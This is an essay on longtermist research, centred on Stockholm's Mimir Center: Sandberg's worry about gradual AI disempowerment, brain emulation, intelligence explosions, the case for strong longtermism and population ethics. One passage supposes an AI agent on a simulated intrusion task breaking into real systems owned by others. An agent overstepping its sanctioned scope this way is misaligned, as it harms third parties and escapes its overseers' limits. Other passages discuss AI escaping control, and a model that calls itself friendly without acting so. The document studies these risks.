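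All of these institutions run on human choices. A farmer decides what to plant based on her knowledge of her own fields and on market prices, which reflect what other people want. If an AI could predict both her fields and demand better than she and the market can, following its instructions would increase output. Sandberg foresees two ways for this to go wrong. AI systems might gradually disempower people without anyone intending it, which would be a failure of alignment. Or it might become rational for people to hand over their autonomy, which he calls "the serfdom conclusion".

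In November 2023 he presented the problem again in *AI Ethics*, an online seminar at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. He called it a "second order alignment problem", because the outcome could be somewhat dystopian even if developers aligned AI with human values. In a later talk, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, he said that individual autonomy might go from essential for material welfare to merely optional. He has also written a book of about 600 pages with the same main title and a subtitle that refers to human autonomy, AI and existential risk.

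*Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, a Stockholm University research project that includes Sandberg, examines the legal side of the question. Legal systems protect liberty, equality before the law and the keeping of promises, and in the project's view these protections let free individuals produce as much as possible together. If a computing entity could produce more without free markets, it might follow that we should discard these values too. The project calls this conclusion "seemingly unattractive" and aims to understand it better.

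It follows only if we value liberty purely for what it produces. Someone who thinks people should run their own lives has the same reason to think so after machines take over the planning. But people's freedom would be harder to defend once it no longer served anyone powerful. Rulers and employers have often respected it because they needed people's work, taxes or service in war, and strikes succeed for the same reason. This political version of Sandberg's worry seems stronger than the philosophical one, and it would also apply to an AI that governed the world benevolently.

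### Emulated minds

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom described how to make an emulated mind. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps by preserving it, cutting it into thin slices and imaging each slice. Software would turn the images into a map of the neurons and their connections, with a model of how each part behaves. A computer would then run the whole model, connected to a simulated or robotic body. Nobody would need to understand how the brain produces thought, as long as the scan captured everything that matters to how it works.

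Developers build today's AI differently. They start with a network whose parameters are random and adjust them until its outputs fit the training data or earn high scores. A language model trained this way learns from the writing of millions of people and is not a copy of any of them, whereas an emulation would inherit one person's memories and character. According to Jebari and Lundborg, an emulation would also be a general agent from the start, because it would inherit the person's productive desires.

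Whether the copy would be the same person is a hard question, as a case with two copies shows. Suppose that scanning destroys Maria's brain and a company starts two emulations of her at nine o'clock. Both remember her childhood and believe they are Maria. At ten, only one of them learns that her mother has died. They are plainly two people by now, since one is grieving and the other isn't. But if each were the same person as Maria, they would have to be the same person as each other. So at most one of them can be Maria, and neither has a better claim than the other.

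If the company had started only one emulation, many people would say that Maria had survived. It seems odd to say that she died in the scanner just because someone started a second. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, Maria has most of what she should care about, because her memories and character continue in both emulations. Anyone who thinks that a person is a living body will say that she died in either case. Courts would still have to decide which emulation owns her apartment and which one owes her debts.

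Anders Sandberg of the Institute for Futures Studies lists large-scale brain emulation among the subjects he has investigated. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which predates the center, he proposed assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain and treating it accordingly, since nobody can yet tell whether software suffers.

In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he called emulation one of his pet ideas and a possible route for humans to become more than biological, given a long list of scientific and philosophical assumptions. He recalled that he and many of his colleagues once feared that scanning brains would lead to AI built on large neural networks that nobody could understand or align, which they saw as a reason to avoid it. Developers have since built opaque neural networks without scanning brains. He finds some comfort in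 how much alignment language models seem to pick up from human text, but he warns that a model that describes itself as friendly may not act that way.

### Where the two views part

Jebari and Lundborg hold that a machine can have superhuman ability without broad goals, and that such a machine will not turn on its makers to pursue its own ends. In Sandberg's multipolar scenario, no machine needs broad goals of its own, since thousands of systems that each do a limited job well could still take over most decisions. Recent AI agents don't fit neatly into either account, because they can work in many fields and take on a new goal whenever someone gives them an instruction. Jebari and Lundborg could count that instruction as an outside influence.

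However, an instruction can lead an agent to do much more than was intended. If a company tells an agent to find a way into a simulated computer network, and someone has connected the simulation to the internet by mistake, an agent bent on finishing the task might break into real systems that belong to other people.

That would be a small-scale version of Iron Ore AI, because a limited task would lead to harmful actions well outside the intended setting. Jebari and Lundborg were right that general agents would come from people who wanted to build them. But several large companies did want to, so there is now less hope of limiting their creation.

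The two views also differ on whether the danger has to come from one dominant agent. Jebari and Lundborg examine what a single machine could become, while Sandberg expects trouble from the way many machines interact. In one example from his Future of Life Institute interview, two people's calendar AIs work out that their owners should record a podcast together, and then suggest it to them. Neither system does anything alarming, but some of the initiative has passed from the people to the software. If Sandberg is right, testing each system alone would not be enough, because every system could pass and people could still lose control of the whole.

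Jebari and Lundborg differ less from Sandberg than it first appears on whether AI can speed up its own development. They expected a prolonged transition, and the ships and building sites Sandberg describes would prolong it too. A slow transition reassures Jebari and Lundborg because organizations would have time to take control, whereas in Sandberg's account organizations gradually hand over control.

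Developers increasingly use AI to help with AI research, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). But even a strong feedback loop, in which AI improves AI, need not produce an explosion in the strict sense, where capability would become infinite at a definite date. The paper shows that this kind of growth, towards a vertical asymptote, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Suppose that AI capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on. The intervals add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. If the intervals are instead 12 months, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, each being 12 divided by the number of the doubling, growth is still faster than exponential. But the sum of these intervals eventually exceeds any fixed period, so capability never becomes infinite.

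The paper's argument depends heavily on how long it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation needs months of training or a new data center, the intervals cannot keep shrinking. This supports Jebari and Lundborg's doubts about an explosion, but growth of the second kind could still be too fast for any organization to supervise.

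## How the center's approach compares with longtermist research elsewhere

The best-known philosophical case for longtermism comes from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill at Oxford. Both had links to the Stockholm institute, and several members of the Mimir Center work on problems their case has to overcome. Greaves and MacAskill defend a demanding version of the view in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good then than in the near future. They define the far future as everything from about a century from now onwards.

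### The case for strong longtermism

The argument starts from the premise that a person's welfare counts equally whenever that person lives, or, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. If we discounted welfare by 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and the far future would no longer dominate. Almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but only 38% of economists who study the subject rejected it in one survey.

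The next premise is that there may be very many future people. If humanity lasts a million years on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ more lives. Settling space or creating conscious software could make the number far larger. Greaves and MacAskill average over the possibilities, so even a 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider conservative, and they also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

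Finally, we must be able to affect those lives in a way we can foresee. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is one, and permanent rule by an AI with bad goals would be another. If we can change the chance of ending up in such a state, the effect won't fade.

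They compare this work with insecticide-treated bed nets, which save about 0.025 lives from malaria per $100. The table gives their estimates of the lives gained, or the equivalent benefit, per $100 spent in other ways.

| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
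| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the smallest estimate, only the AI work beats bed nets. Anyone who finds space settlement too speculative must therefore base the case on AI, where Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001%, the benefit in the first column would drop from 100 lives to 0.001. They think figures that low are unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

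Even if the argument for longtermism succeeds, it may apply to few decisions. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney write that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, leaving open whether there are many ways to improve the far future and whether these should determine nearly every choice we make.

### Arrhenius and Campbell on population ethics

In the figures for asteroids and pandemics, each additional happy life counts as a gain, even if the person would otherwise never exist. Whether that is right is a question for population ethics. Gustaf Arrhenius and Tim Campbell edited *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics* (2022) with two colleagues from the institute's climate ethics project. In that project, which was separate from the center, researchers studied what we owe to future people when our choices also affect who will exist and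 how many.

A simple example shows why the subject is hard. Suppose a life scored at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a life at 3 is barely worth living, and a life at 100 is wonderful.

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 people at 101, and 990 others at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| B | the same 1,000 people, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

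A+ seems better than A, because the original ten people gain and everyone else has a life worth living. B seems better than A+, because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. It follows that B is better than A, so a population of a thousand people with lives barely worth living is better than one of ten people with wonderful lives. Derek Parfit called the large-scale version of this result the repugnant conclusion. To avoid it, we have to reject one of the two comparisons or deny that B must be better than A whenever B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A.

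In *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (2000), Arrhenius proved that weaker assumptions lead to similar problems. The theorem covers theories that rank populations only by people's welfare. Any such theory that meets three modest conditions has at least one of three unwelcome implications: it entails the repugnant conclusion, it ranks an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with more welfare, or it sometimes ranks adding people whose lives are bad for them above adding people whose lives are worth living.

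Population ethics matters for longtermism because the value of preventing extinction depends on which theory one accepts. Adding up everyone's welfare makes extinction astronomically bad, but it leads to the repugnant conclusion. Averaging welfare avoids that conclusion, but it implies that another million years of people living about as well as we do would add no value.

Longtermists can accept the repugnant conclusion. In 2021 two Stockholm researchers, Campbell and H. Orri Stefánsson, joined Greaves, MacAskill and more than twenty others in a statement that an adequate theory of population ethics does not have to avoid it.

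Greaves and MacAskill also have a reply that doesn't depend on extinction. In the AI scenarios they describe, a huge population exists whether or not things go well, and our choice affects how good those lives are. Most theories agree that better lives are preferable when the number of people is roughly fixed. This is a strong reply, but the two futures would still contain different people. On a strict view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, neither future would be worse than the other, though Greaves and MacAskill consider such views implausible. The reply also makes their case rely even more on AI, which it already relied on when the future was small.

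### Roussos on outcomes nobody has thought of

Joe Roussos challenges the claim that we can foresee the effects of our actions. Longtermists usually use Bayesian reasoning, in which they give each possibility a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. This method doesn't account for learning about a possibility one had never considered, and there are likely to be more such possibilities the further ahead we look. Roussos presented this problem at the Global Priorities Institute's *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research* in 2021, two years before the center began.

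Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the worry with a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific and industrial revolutions. He might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead, and we may be in a similar position.

Katie Steele and Stefánsson, Roussos's colleague at the center, proved that a rational person cannot expect her probabilities to change when she becomes aware of new possibilities. Her probabilities may change, but she has no reason to adjust them in advance. Roussos still recommended keeping the intuitive doubt and using Bayesian reasoning with caution, though the result might seem to imply that she should carry on as before.

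Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can add a catch-all possibility, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value. A decision can be reasonable given what we know now even if we would later decide differently. They add that uncertainty is a reason to fund research or to save money until someone finds a better use for it.

We can easily add a catch-all for the outcomes we can't list, but it is hard to value. Suppose the outcomes we can list are worth 10 on average and have a combined probability of 90%. If everything else is worth c on average, the project is worth 9 + 0.1c, which is negative when c is below −90. For a decision that could affect trillions of lives, −90 on this scale may not be extreme, and we have little evidence about what c is. If we call the decision reasonable, the decision-maker is protected from blame but still doesn't know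 which value of c to use.

In joint work, Roussos and Jebari also argue that when an existential risk is tiny, the side effects of efforts to reduce it may pose a larger one. Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid example puts the chance of a very large impact in the next century at 1 in 150 million and the chance that it would cause extinction at 1%, and assumes that preparation would remove 5% of this risk. Preparation would therefore lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion. If its side effects raised the chance by more than that, perhaps because a state misused the means of moving asteroids, it would do more harm than good.

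The assumed gain from AI safety is much larger, at 1 in 100,000 per billion dollars, so it could outweigh much larger side effects. But those side effects are harder to list.

Roussos has continued to work on how people should revise their beliefs when a new possibility appears. Under one existing rule, the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same, so someone who thought rain had a 60% chance and sunshine 40%, and who then gives hail 10%, should move to 54% and 36%. There are counterexamples to this rule, and in a 2025 article listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Roussos proposed separating the change into two stages. The person first revises what she is aware of, and then extends her beliefs to cover it. Longtermists, however, have to make decisions before the new possibility appears, when such a rule does not yet apply.

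### Stefánsson on risk and caution

Stefánsson's work does not fit the common picture of longtermism as a cautious view. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019), he proved that two plausible versions of that principle are hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. A rule against every avoidable chance of catastrophe would forbid almost everything, since even a new trade route could spread a deadly disease.

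In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson argues that people who take a long view should often accept more risk. Suppose a treatment has an equal chance of lowering a patient's wellbeing by 1 unit and of raising it by 2. A risk-averse doctor might refuse to use it on one patient. If the doctor could treat 100 patients whose results were independent, the expected gain would be 50 units and the chance of an overall loss only 0.04%, so even a fairly cautious doctor should go ahead. A government that looks far ahead can likewise see each risky policy as one of many.

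He also argues that social experiments, such as legalising recreational drugs, can be worth more over several generations than over one, because a government can stop those that fail and keep those that succeed. Suppose legalisation is equally likely to make each generation 100 units worse off or 200 units better off, and the government counts a loss three times as heavily as an equal gain. For one generation, the policy is worth half of 200 minus half of 300, which is −50. If the government can stop a failed experiment after one generation and keep a successful one for ten, the policy is worth half of 2,000 minus half of 300, which is 850.

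The argument depends on people being able to stop and making good use of what they learn. Stefánsson also assumes a population of fixed size, so his model does not cover extinction. Bundling gambles makes extinction more likely, since a hundred independent gambles that each carry a 1% chance of it together carry a 63% chance. Sandberg and Soryl wanted a moratorium on releasing microbes on distant planets. The argument does not support such releases either, because nobody could call the microbes back.

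Greaves and MacAskill say that risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism, because the work they recommend prevents catastrophes. A longtermist can accept this and still follow Stefánsson in taking more risks with reversible policies. He adds a reason to treat a failed policy as a different kind of danger from a lost future.

### The center and its counterparts in England

Anders Sandberg came to the center from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. The institute's researchers came from several disciplines and worked on technical AI safety, AI governance, biological risks and the very long-term future.

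The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, had a narrower approach. Its researchers used philosophy and economics to ask how to do the most good with limited resources. Greaves was its founding director from 2017 to 2022. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, founded in 2012, works more closely with scientists and policymakers, on subjects including engineered diseases, climate change and AI.

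The Mimir Center's method was closest to that of the Global Priorities Institute, and the two had people in common. Roussos and Sandberg spoke at the institute's 2021 workshop, where Sandberg and David Manheim argued that physics sets a finite limit on how much value our decisions can create. Stefánsson's paper is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. The book opens its case for longtermism with Greaves and MacAskill's paper but also includes critics. In their paper on world governance, Jebari and Adler tried to answer an objection from Thorstad, who was still an affiliate of the institute when the book came out.

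Greaves also led a project called "Longtermism" at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm in 2022–2023. According to the institute, the project studied whether decisions can take account of consequences long after the decision-maker's death. The National Philanthropic Trust, an American charity that passes on donors' money, gave it a grant of 2.11 million kronor. The institute listed the project separately from the center, which had about five times as much funding. MacAskill's talk there in June 2023 was also an institute event rather than a center one.

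All of these groups received money from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to the movement, supported both Oxford institutes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found and fund the Cambridge center. The Mimir Center has similar backing through its grant from Effective Giving.

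The Mimir Center's list of questions included climate and animals, but these topics also came up in longtermist research elsewhere. The Oxford workshop in 2021 had five talks on meat or animal welfare and a keynote on climate catastrophes. The center's use of international relations is more distinctive, since its main paper relies on theories of why states fight and cooperate.

The wider institute also approached population differently. Greaves and MacAskill think it is at least plausible that technology will one day support a trillion people, and under their main assumptions, more happy people make the world better. In the institute's project on sustainable population, Arrhenius, Emma Engström, Jebari, Roussos and others studied how many people the Earth can support at a given level of wellbeing and how to achieve a stable or shrinking population. The two aims can be compatible, because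 a smaller population now might last longer, but they point to different policies this century.

Arrhenius and Campbell also helped survey people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies that would benefit future generations. The Institute for Futures Studies reports that people generally wanted to help and were willing to pay. This suggests that governments neglect the future for reasons other than public indifference, although it is easier to say in a survey that you would pay than to actually pay.

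The center differed most from longtermist research elsewhere in having no AI safety program. Its members disagreed about how advanced AI might escape human control, and none of its known work tried to make AI systems safer. Greaves and MacAskill's argument for longtermism relies on AI both if the future population is small and if extinction isn't clearly bad. The center's researchers therefore tested the philosophical premises of longtermism more than the practical claim about AI on which it most depends.

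### Four paths for civilization

Sandberg had helped to map the long-term future before he joined the center. In 2017 he and the mathematician Olle Häggström hosted a workshop in Gothenburg that led to a paper with 14 authors. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, sorted the possible futures into four types:

- status quo trajectories, in which civilization stays broadly as it is
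- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do it great harm
- technological transformation trajectories, in which radical inventions set it on a different course
- astronomical trajectories, in which it spreads beyond Earth

AI belongs to the third type, together with advanced biotechnology and machines that build things atom by atom. But the types overlap, because an AI that escaped control could cause a catastrophe and a helpful one could make it easier to settle space. Knowing that AI belongs to the third type therefore gives little indication of whether its effects will be good. Baum and colleagues expected the status quo to end, because a civilization will eventually either die out or change profoundly.

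Their most useful analysis concerns whether survivors of a catastrophe would rebuild, since the long-term future could still be ruined if they never did. Survivors would probably recover farming, because books and productive crops would remain. Recovering industry is less certain because it arose independently only once, in Britain, and people have already burned the most accessible fossil fuels, though ruined cities would be full of processed metal.

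A long delay could matter even if survivors rebuilt. The expansion of the universe may gradually carry distant galaxies out of reach, in which case a civilization that set out later would never achieve all it could have. Baum and colleagues tentatively concluded that extinction may not be in a different class from other very large disasters.

That conclusion matters for the center's paper about world governance, because a world authority that prevented extinction but left civilization vulnerable to permanent collapse would remove only part of the danger. Sandberg co-wrote the paper on trajectories four years before the center existed, and it is the closest any member is known to have come to the center's question about social collapse.
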